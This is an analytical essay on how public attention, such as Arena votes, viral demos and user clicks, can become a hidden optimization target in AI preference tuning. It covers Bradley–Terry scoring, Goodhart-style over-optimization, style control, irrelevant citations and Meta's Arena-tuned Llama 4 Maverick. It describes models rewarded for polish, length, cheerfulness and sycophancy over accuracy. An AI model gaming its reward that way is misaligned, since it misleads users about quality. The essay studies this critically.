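# Social media virality as a hidden optimization target in AI model development

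## How public attention could become a training target

When AI companies release models, members of the public post striking outputs on social media, vote on ranking sites for the better of two anonymous answers, and click on the reply they prefer inside chat products. Developers can see these reactions, which may have begun to influence what they build, how they train it and which results they show, without anyone intending to please the public.

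A model could generate two different web apps from the same one-line request for a restaurant booking page. The first has a full-screen photograph and a calendar that slides open, but its "Reserve" button only displays a thank-you message and doesn't store the booking. The second is a grey form with four fields that saves the reservation, rejects double bookings and keeps its records after a restart. The first app looks much better in a fifteen-second screen recording, so people are more likely to share it even though it doesn't work.

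That sharing is called virality, the rapid spread of an output or demo from person to person. The missing booking code is a failure of hidden quality, a property of an output that a quick look does not reveal. Other hidden qualities include security and calibration, which is the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right.

The claim is that attention acts as a hidden optimization target in AI development, and that qualities that are hard to see suffer as a result. A target is hidden, in the sense used here, if developers neither declare it as a goal nor write it into the training objective (the quantity that training pushes up), yet it affects their decisions. For example, a team might train several versions of a model and keep whichever one demos best. A company that adds thumbs-up clicks to its training may do just as much damage, but that is a different failure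 because its engineers can see the term in the objective and reduce its weight. The claim doesn't assume bad faith, since a team can choose the best demo without wanting broken apps.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habits

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. At that stage, it does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant, answers in two sentences and stops. The difference comes from post-training, the training after a model has learned to predict text, which shapes how it answers and behaves.

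Some post-training teaches a model to imitate example answers to questions. Some gives it problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers, and rewards correct solutions. Public taste does not directly affect those checks, and this kind of reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the computing behind leading models. The claim that virality is a hidden optimization target can therefore apply to only part of a model's training. That part is preference tuning, which depends on which responses people like.

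In preference tuning, people, often paid labelers, read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then train a reward model on those choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for each answer, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The model under development then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

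Nobody in this chain has to explain why one answer was better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, not correct, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A hidden quality therefore affects the reward only to the extent that someone noticed it. If the labelers never pressed "Reserve", their choices give the reward model no signal to favor the app that works.

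Companies combine several such signals. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that when it defines rewards for ChatGPT, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

### One formula for votes and rewards

The most common reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise choices into one strength score per competitor. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

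P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths. It is one half when they are equal, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, for an option that leads by exactly 1. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable.

The same formula produces the rankings on Arena, the public site (formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena) where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. Arena first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which update after every game and so give recent games more weight. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site's operators switched because they have the entire history of votes and most models do not improve between games as a chess player might. They count a tie as half a win and half a loss.

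Leaderboards still report scores on a chess-like scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by what they build, uses the formula rating = 1000 + (400/ln 10) × strength, so one unit of strength is about 174 points and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Leads at the top are smaller. *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of data-science agents by human preference, calculates that Claude Opus 5's 133.1-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means odds of 2.15 to 1, or a win in roughly 68% of contests. A 20-point lead would mean winning 53%, so a company can top a leaderboard with a model that loses nearly half its contests against the runner-up.

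A stored vote consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, which is the record that reward-model training needs. Because the formula is also shared, developers who decide to move votes from the scoreboard into the training data need no new mathematics and hardly any new engineering.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* attributes the later, better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 paper by Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities. In post-training, the effect is called over-optimization. The reward score keeps rising, while real quality rises for a time and then falls.

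*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model can produce three outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, at 2%, with true quality 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. Suppose that feature is surface polish, and the rare output scores 1 on it while the others score 0. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the lowest-quality output gets the highest reward.

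Training then multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the total to 100%. A smaller λ makes training favor high-reward outputs more strongly. Average true quality is 0.74 before training and rises to 0.82 at λ = 0.1, because the best output becomes more likely relative to the middling one. At λ = 0.02, the polished but poor output makes up 86% of the model's outputs, and average quality drops to 0.47. A developer who checked the results at λ = 0.1 would have had good reason to lower λ further.

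Developers limit how hard they optimize against a reward model, most often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They can also test for over-optimization. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment at Anthropic that split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test can detect quirks of a single reward model, but not a mistake that all the raters share, such as failing to look past polished presentation, because both halves of the data contain it.

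Selection can apply optimization pressure without further training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of why preference training leads models to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, also covers "best-of-N" selection, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The model doesn't change, but a larger N tends to produce a winner with a more extreme reward. The same plausibly applies to choosing between models. A company that trains N versions of a model and releases the one a crowd likes best has optimized for the crowd's approval, even if that approval was not part of any training objective. With only a few versions, the pressure is mild compared with a full run of reinforcement learning, but it can recur with every release.

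### Three audiences, three signals

An audience signal is any measure of what onlookers or users like. There are at least three kinds, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Most people who publicly share a model's output have never run the model. They see one output that somebody picked, usually a picture, a game or a website, often with the company's name on it. Views and reposts are counted for that output alone, with no record of how it compared with others, so they can't be used to calculate a win rate. The counts also depend on the model's fame, its maker's following and novelty.

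According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that visitors cast while both models' names are hidden count toward the rankings. Voters also bring their own prompts, so a company cannot pick the example. But the votes are still fast judgments by a particular crowd, and an answer's length and formatting can sway them. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there". The two replies to these greetings often barely differed, yet voters named a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. People seem at least as willing to pick a winner when the replies are nearly the same. Reviewing earlier research, Jung and colleagues conclude that preference votes favor perceived helpfulness and only weakly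 constrain correctness, honesty and safety.

People using a product for their own tasks give feedback when they click thumbs-up, choose between two replies, ask for another try or close the tab. They are in the best position to discover problems such as a booking form that doesn't save anything, provided they try the form before giving feedback. Outsiders rarely see this data, and companies use it differently. Lambert notes that some applications train future models on these choices and others only use them to compare models, while image generators such as Midjourney fine-tune on which picture a user selected.

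A viral clip is no evidence that a model wins blind votes, and a high Arena score does not show that a company trained on its users' clicks.

### Where attention can enter

Public attention can first influence model development through funding. When a company or its investors decide which projects get staff and computing time, a product that drew a crowd has an advantage. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Leaderboard Hacking* that preference rankings affect publicity, funding decisions and, eventually, developers' revenue. They give this as their reason for studying vote manipulation and do not measure these effects.

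Developers choose which version to release at a later stage. Arena tests unreleased models under codenames and tells its visitors that their voice can "directly influence which models move forward". It also sells evaluations to AI companies, so it has reason to stress that influence. Developers don't have to follow visitors' preferences. Lambert reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open model, passed over potential versions with the highest scores on chat benchmarks in favor of one that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. Those benchmarks used AI models as judges in place of human readers, but the team faced the same kind of temptation to choose the version with the most popular answers.

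The third route for public attention is the data for the reward model, and it is the only one that changes a model's behavior directly. The last is the choice of examples for the launch. A one-shot demo, an output that a company or user presents as the result of a single prompt, doesn't change the model it advertises. It may still influence the next model if the public learns from it what to look for and developers learn what gets noticed. Lambert describes how this could happen: post-training is the quickest and cheapest place to add a feature, so product questions soon become training questions, and developers move solutions that work into earlier stages of training.

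### Four questions for a case

A case supports the full claim only if the answer to each of these is yes:

1. Does the audience reward the feature?
2. Does the company watch the signal?
3. Does the company select or train on it?
4. Does a hidden quality get worse as a result?

Outsiders can often tell whether an audience rewards something, since votes and view counts are partly public. They can also tell fairly easily whether a company watches those reactions, because companies advertise their rankings. It is much harder to tell whether the reactions affect how the company selects or trains its models. A company that trains on leaderboard results would look much the same from outside as one that watches the leaderboard closely but trains on something else. Lambert writes that the training of a model's personality was still largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, and that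 the field should understand it in order to know how companies change models to raise engagement.

Without the question about harm, the claim would be a criticism of every pleasant product. Lambert argues that style is a large part of what people value in an answer, and that a model that is more fun to use gives people something real. That seems right, and it means that popularity alone does not prove harm. Showing harm requires separate evidence, ideally a comparison between two versions of one model, only one of which was developed under pressure to please the public. Such comparisons are hard to get. Without one, a good-looking booking page that stores no bookings might be the result of a company seeking public approval, or it might only mean that working back-end code is harder to generate than a sliding calendar.

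## Chatbot Arena votes and writing style

Arena has released large samples of its votes, along with the answers being compared. This makes blind votes the easiest audience signal for outsiders to study. They can check, for example, whether longer, more cheerful or better-formatted answers win more often. The results show more about what an audience rewards than about how companies respond to it.

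### How style control changes a score

A Chatbot Arena visitor reads two anonymous answers and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a visitor who continues the conversation after voting gets two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation, though one conversation had 118 votes.

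Arena filters votes before counting them. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two filters from July 2025. One removes some of the most frequently repeated prompts, which cuts about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model identify itself, which account for less than 4%.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit takes no account of why an answer won. A model that wins by being right gets the same credit as one that wins by writing twice as much. The site's operators published a correction in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

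P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz))).

The β terms are the model coefficients, the same strengths as before. In the new term, z measures how far the two answers differ in some feature of style, and γ, the style coefficient, measures how much that difference matters to voters. Fitting all the coefficients at once can separate style from strength because, over thousands of votes, the same model sometimes gives the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If it wins more often when its answer is longer, γ goes up, and models that usually write long answers get a lower β.

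For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B),

with length counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Dividing by the sum turns the gap into a proportion. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalizes the result without specifying how, so one unit of z doesn't correspond to a fixed number of words. If the method is the usual one, division by the standard deviation, one unit is a gap of fairly typical size for the dataset.

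If two models are equally strong, γ is 0.25 and model A's answer is one unit longer, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−0.25), or about 56%. One unit of strength is about 174 points on the leaderboard's scale, so the extra length is worth 43 points. A model that is 43 points weaker could therefore tie with a stronger one in the ordinary ranking by always answering one unit longer, but the style-controlled ranking would put the stronger model ahead.

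### The 2024 result

The actual estimate for length was 0.249. The other features that LMSYS measured were Markdown elements, the simple marks that chat sites display as headings, bold text and lists. With all four features in the regression, their effects were:

| Feature | γ | Win chance with a one-unit advantage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
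| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

Length was the dominant style factor in Chatbot Arena votes. When LMSYS left it out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Longer answers presumably contain more lists and bold text, so those coefficients included some of the effect of length. Any feature missing from a regression can distort the other coefficients in this way.

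Correcting for style moved two small, cheap models down the overall ranking, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but its own tables show the model staying 6th overall under the full correction and rising only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts. ChatGPT-4o-latest came first with or without the correction, so style did not fully explain the top of the ranking.

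All these models are long out of date, but the result is still evidence that style could place a small model among much larger ones in the Arena rankings. It does not show why GPT-4o-mini wrote long, well-formatted answers. OpenAI might have tuned it for Arena, or the style might have come from unrelated training.

### Cheerfulness and emojis

In 2025 Arena added emojis and tone to the style features, after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional than older ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a cheerful explanation of a disease would still count as positive.

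Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. When the regression controlled for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose answers were plainer, rose.

A 64% win rate would mean an advantage of about 100 points if tone alone produced it, but it probably didn't. The figure groups answers by tone without accounting for which model wrote them, so if newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, some of the 64% comes from their ability. The regression is better evidence because it estimates each model's strength separately, and in it a positive tone still had a strong effect after Arena removed the formatting features.

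Surprisingly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to people who sometimes ask a chatbot to insult them for fun, then prefer the one that does it with conviction. In those cases the user asked for the tone, so a regression that controls for it as style removes credit the model earned by following the request.

### Style control becomes the default

Arena first offered style control as an alternative view. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025 on Hugging Face shows the uncorrected rank in the main column and the style-controlled rank beside it. Grok-3 ranked first without style control and third with it.

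Style control seems to have been Arena's default by late August 2025. On August 26, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, an exception that would have been unnecessary if ordinary scores were already the default. The changelog begins in mid-July 2025 and has no entry for the switch to style control, which suggests that it happened earlier that year. In October 2026, LLM Reference, a site that compares models, still labeled the style-controlled text ranking as the default view. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

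The default style control may not correct for tone. The vote data that LMArena released in mid-2025 included token and Markdown counts for this correction, but no tone labels. If the default ranking used only those counts, a cheerful tone still raised a model's score after length no longer did.

Arena has since used the same method to correct for biases unrelated to writing style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into blind contests. Voters in these contests favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias when it began counting these votes in May.

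### How strong the style effect is now

LMArena reported that its style coefficients stayed "fairly stable" up to the summer of 2025. In a separate analysis of the same 2025 votes, Liu (2026) tried to predict winners from 11 surface features, such as word count and paragraph count. Given one winning and one losing case at random, the style-only model ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By a standard measure of fit, however, it improved on guessing by only 4.4%, so votes depend mostly on other factors.

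Liu then looked at contests between models whose overall win rates differed by less than five percentage points. Predictions based on style scored 58.5%, and predictions based on which models were competing scored 53%. Liu concludes that the top of Arena has become a beauty pageant in which formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

That claim is too strong, because Liu selected these contests for the models' nearly equal win rates, which made win rates almost useless for predicting them. Style's 58.5% is a weak signal that looks good only by comparison. The drop in the word-count coefficient from 0.58 to 0.14 in close contests is more informative. It suggests that much of the raw advantage of long answers came from stronger models writing more. LMSYS's estimate avoids that particular error because its regression includes each model's strength.

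Liu also scored each answer for flattery and found no detectable relation between the score and winning. This is consistent with the sentiment study, since an answer can be cheerful without praising the user. Arena voters' preference for warm answers is therefore poor evidence that they prefer flattery.

A different group of users showed similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built inside the data company's chat application, which occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer a blind comparison. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but slower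 models may have given better answers in ways the regression missed.

### Citations that support nothing

Readers can see a response's length and tone at a glance, but they have to open a cited web page to check whether it supports a sentence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how voters treat such citations. For seven weeks in spring 2025, they ran a section of Arena in which every model could search the web, and they collected about 12,650 votes.

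Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). To test whether the citations had to support the claims they were attached to, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split each answer into claims. The pipeline then fetched the page cited for each claim and classified it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

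Of the Arena results, this one comes closest to showing that voters reward the appearance of quality rather than quality itself, because a link that does not support its sentence gives the reader false reassurance. However, the "irrelevant" category included pages on related topics and claims that went slightly beyond their source, as well as invented connections, and a reader might find some of those pages useful. A language model assigned the labels, and 800 conversations are a small part of the dataset.

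Other results in the same study make the voters look more sensible. On simple factual questions, the length coefficient was 0.156, less than half the overall 0.334, so voters favored length less when they only needed a fact. Citing Wikipedia slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning. Miroyan and colleagues read the losing answers and found that the cited articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

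### Voters who know the subject

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. Its 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When a second expert judged the same pair of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. In Search Arena, experts who rechecked 100 votes agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties.

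The two groups of voters differed most over citations:

| Style coefficient | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (together with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | −0.154 (together with irrelevant ones) |

The researchers rewarded citations that supported the text and penalized those that didn't. Zhao and colleagues see both this and the smaller length effect as signs that the votes were more reliable.

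Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because SciArena also changed what its voters saw. Both models worked from the same 30 passages, and a language model removed Markdown before the answers appeared. Perhaps ordinary voters would also check sources if they had an hour of training and saw answers without headings. The coefficients also may not be on the same scale, since each depends on how much answers varied on its own site. An unsupported citation helped in one setting and hurt in the other, and this difference in sign is harder to explain away than the differences in size.

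*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with a more flexible regression, in which the effect of each feature can vary by pair of models, subject and type of question. It also separated the number of citations from their diversity, so an answer that cites four papers once each counts as more diverse than one that cites a single paper four times.

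Researchers preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. Increasing citation diversity by one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered it by 3.5 points. The original SciArena analysis had found a small positive effect for the number of citations in the same votes, so the direction of the effect depended on what else the regression took into account.

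Length had no significant effect in the reanalysis, but it was the strongest predictor in the second dataset, 169 comparisons from a project called ResearchQA. A typical-sized advantage in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, although the judges were PhD-level annotators. Expertise evidently doesn't make people indifferent to length in every setting. However, the sample is small and every comparison involved the same two models, so the result may depend heavily on how those two write. The ResearchQA judges also penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points, which suggests that they were reading with some care.

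### Is a preference for style a mistake?

All these studies of human votes are observational. People chose between answers as the models wrote them, and nobody varied the style while holding the content fixed. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and said it hoped to run randomized trials. The obvious design would be to write a long and a short version of one answer with the same facts, then show voters one or the other at random against the same opponent.

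Length may be a proxy for substance. LMSYS gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that sets out its steps, which makes it longer but may also make it more accurate and easier to check. In that case, style control would deduct points the model had earned. The same doubt applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from first to fourth on Scale AI's ranking, because the figures don't show whether its answers were padded or thorough.

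A preference for good formatting is not necessarily an error either. Someone following a recipe or fixing a router can find the next step faster in a numbered list than in a block of prose, so an evaluation that ignored formatting would not measure how useful the answer was. A preference for irrelevant citations is more likely to be a real mistake, so the Search Arena result deserves more weight than the larger and better-known effect of length.

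Whether the voters were right matters less for training. Even if people choose longer answers only because those answers explain more, a reward model trained on their votes can still learn to reward length, which is easier to detect than a good explanation. Hou and colleagues note that language models that judge answers can learn to rely on a feature even if it doesn't cause people's preferences. On the ResearchQA comparisons, three of the four models they tested favored longer answers. The exception, Skywork, was the only one built as a reward model, so the bias is evidently avoidable.

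Style control doesn't remove this risk, because it corrects the public ranking but not the recorded votes. A developer who trains on those votes has to correct for style separately.

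## Llama 4 Maverick and private testing before launch

In spring 2025, Meta acted on Arena voters' taste for long, cheerful answers. It tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation, entered that version on Arena and advertised the score, but released a different version to the public.

### The launch and the correction

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on April 5, 2025, with weights that anyone could download. The launch announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), listed a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. This version, which differed from the one people could download, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that researchers then found a line in Meta's materials describing the version on LMArena as "optimized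 for conversationality".

Arena responded within three days, saying Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's blind contests and promised to test the downloadable version.

In those battles, the experimental Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It was matched against other models, so the battles don't directly compare it with the released Maverick. But several testers had already noticed that Maverick performed differently on Arena than elsewhere. With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth.

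The released version entered the ranking soon afterwards and was 32nd by April 12. The Decoder cautions that many models had nearly the same score, and that Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below an older Qwen model. Maverick's rank therefore doesn't mean it was a bad model. But style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, while the released version ranked thirty places lower. This suggests that Meta's tuning probably changed more than the length and formatting that style control measured, perhaps including the tone.

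Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules, but Arena has since tightened them. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants a score before a model is public must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can evaluate the public version.

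### Meta's account

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena". This makes the high score sound like a side effect. Later that month, however, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning.

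Zuckerberg also said that optimizing too much for such benchmarks "has led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's assistant. He had an obvious reason to play down Arena, because the released Maverick was then in 35th place. But his remark is also rare testimony from inside a company that blind votes and users' behavior can differ. He said Meta would instead follow what its users reported and their "revealed preferences", which are also audience signals.

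A separate rumor held that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of standard benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied this and blamed the uneven quality people saw on unfinished implementations of the model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to LeCun, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun had said he had almost no part in the language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known about the tuning firsthand.

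Maverick is strong evidence that a company will build a model to please voters, but weak evidence that this harms qualities voters can't see. None of these accounts compares the accuracy of the two versions, and developers downloaded the version that wasn't tuned for voters. The people misled were those who chose Maverick because of its rank. The target was not hidden from Meta's engineers, who tuned the model on purpose. A hidden target is more likely to arise when a company tries many versions and lets the voters choose.

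### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Arena lets companies test private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that appear under an alias. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice as part of an audit of 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find private variants, they collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025.

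Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the variants' scores, so it remains unknown whether the experimental Maverick scored highest among the 27 or was a version that Meta would have chosen anyway.

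They also point to how quickly first place changed hands. An experimental Gemini took it on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini version retook first place a day later. They argue that Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in that week, so it probably had several versions in testing at once. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether Google used the votes to choose between them.

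Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

The number of battles matters because each one gives the developer data. A company that runs its own model and connects it to Arena receives every prompt visitors send it, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for at most 20% of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models combined 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka. Private variants widen the gap because each one collects more prompts.

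About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A developer with plenty of recent data can therefore predict some of the prompts in next month's test.

### Training on Arena data

To test how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on example answers. Each copy had the same training budget, but samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of its training data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

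They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. Each copy and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112%, and most of the improvement came with the first 30%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to Arena-like prompts.

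ArenaHard uses a language model to choose between answers to one kind of prompt. Its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, so it is a reasonable substitute for human voters when comparing ordinary models. The correlation might be weaker for models trained on Arena conversations, because that training could raise the judge's ratings more than people's. The experiment also can't distinguish better answers from more appealing ones. Training on the questions people ask should make a model better at answering them, but MMLU wouldn't detect that improvement, or a decline in honesty or working code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Arena data helps a model on tests like Arena, but it provides little evidence about qualities that voters can't easily see.

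### How much picking the winner adds

A company can also gain from private testing without training on anything. Suppose it submits N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each variant's measured score differs from μ by a random error, because the number of votes is limited. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error σ, the best measured score is on average

E[best score] = μ + c_N σ,

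where c_N is the average maximum of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all N draws fall below x is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

c_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the density of the bell curve. The result is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27. The best of 27 identical models will therefore seem to be about two standard errors better than it is.

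With n votes between evenly matched models and no ties, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n. Near a 50% win rate, a small change in the win rate corresponds to a change four times as large in Bradley–Terry strength, so the standard error of the strength is 2/√n. The leaderboard uses 174 points per unit of strength, so the standard error in points, σ, is roughly 347/√n.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 27 |
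|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 5 points | 7 points |

A model with a 13-point lead wins about 52% of contests, an advantage hardly anyone would notice in use. It can still affect the model's rank because the top models are so close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place, so 13 points of luck could move a model up four places.

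Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and the winner's average lead over the group is c_N times that. On average, a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the lead is real. With 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and a τ of 20 points, the winner would measure about 42 points above the average variant, with about 38 of those points real and 4 due to luck.

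More votes would remove the 4 points but not the 38. "Real" here means only that the variant is better at winning votes. The company has found its best reasoner if the variants differ mainly in reasoning ability, but if they differ mainly in the length or warmth of their answers, it has selected for that instead.

Singh and colleagues ran a small test of how far apart model variants score. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, that 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which makes a real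 difference likely. But this is a single pair of models, so how far apart variants typically score remains uncertain.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the paper's findings. Its strongest objection was to the size of the selection effect. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20, and these can't both be right. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, or slightly less with ties. LMArena's figure is therefore plausible, and the 100-point figure is far too high for luck alone.

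*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the reply, explains the discrepancy by noting that the simulation mixed random error with true differences between variants. It describes finding the better variant as "part of a benchmark's job". This answers the charge that companies win by luck, but it doesn't address the concern that voters choose the wrong variant, because it assumes that the variant with the most votes is the best model.

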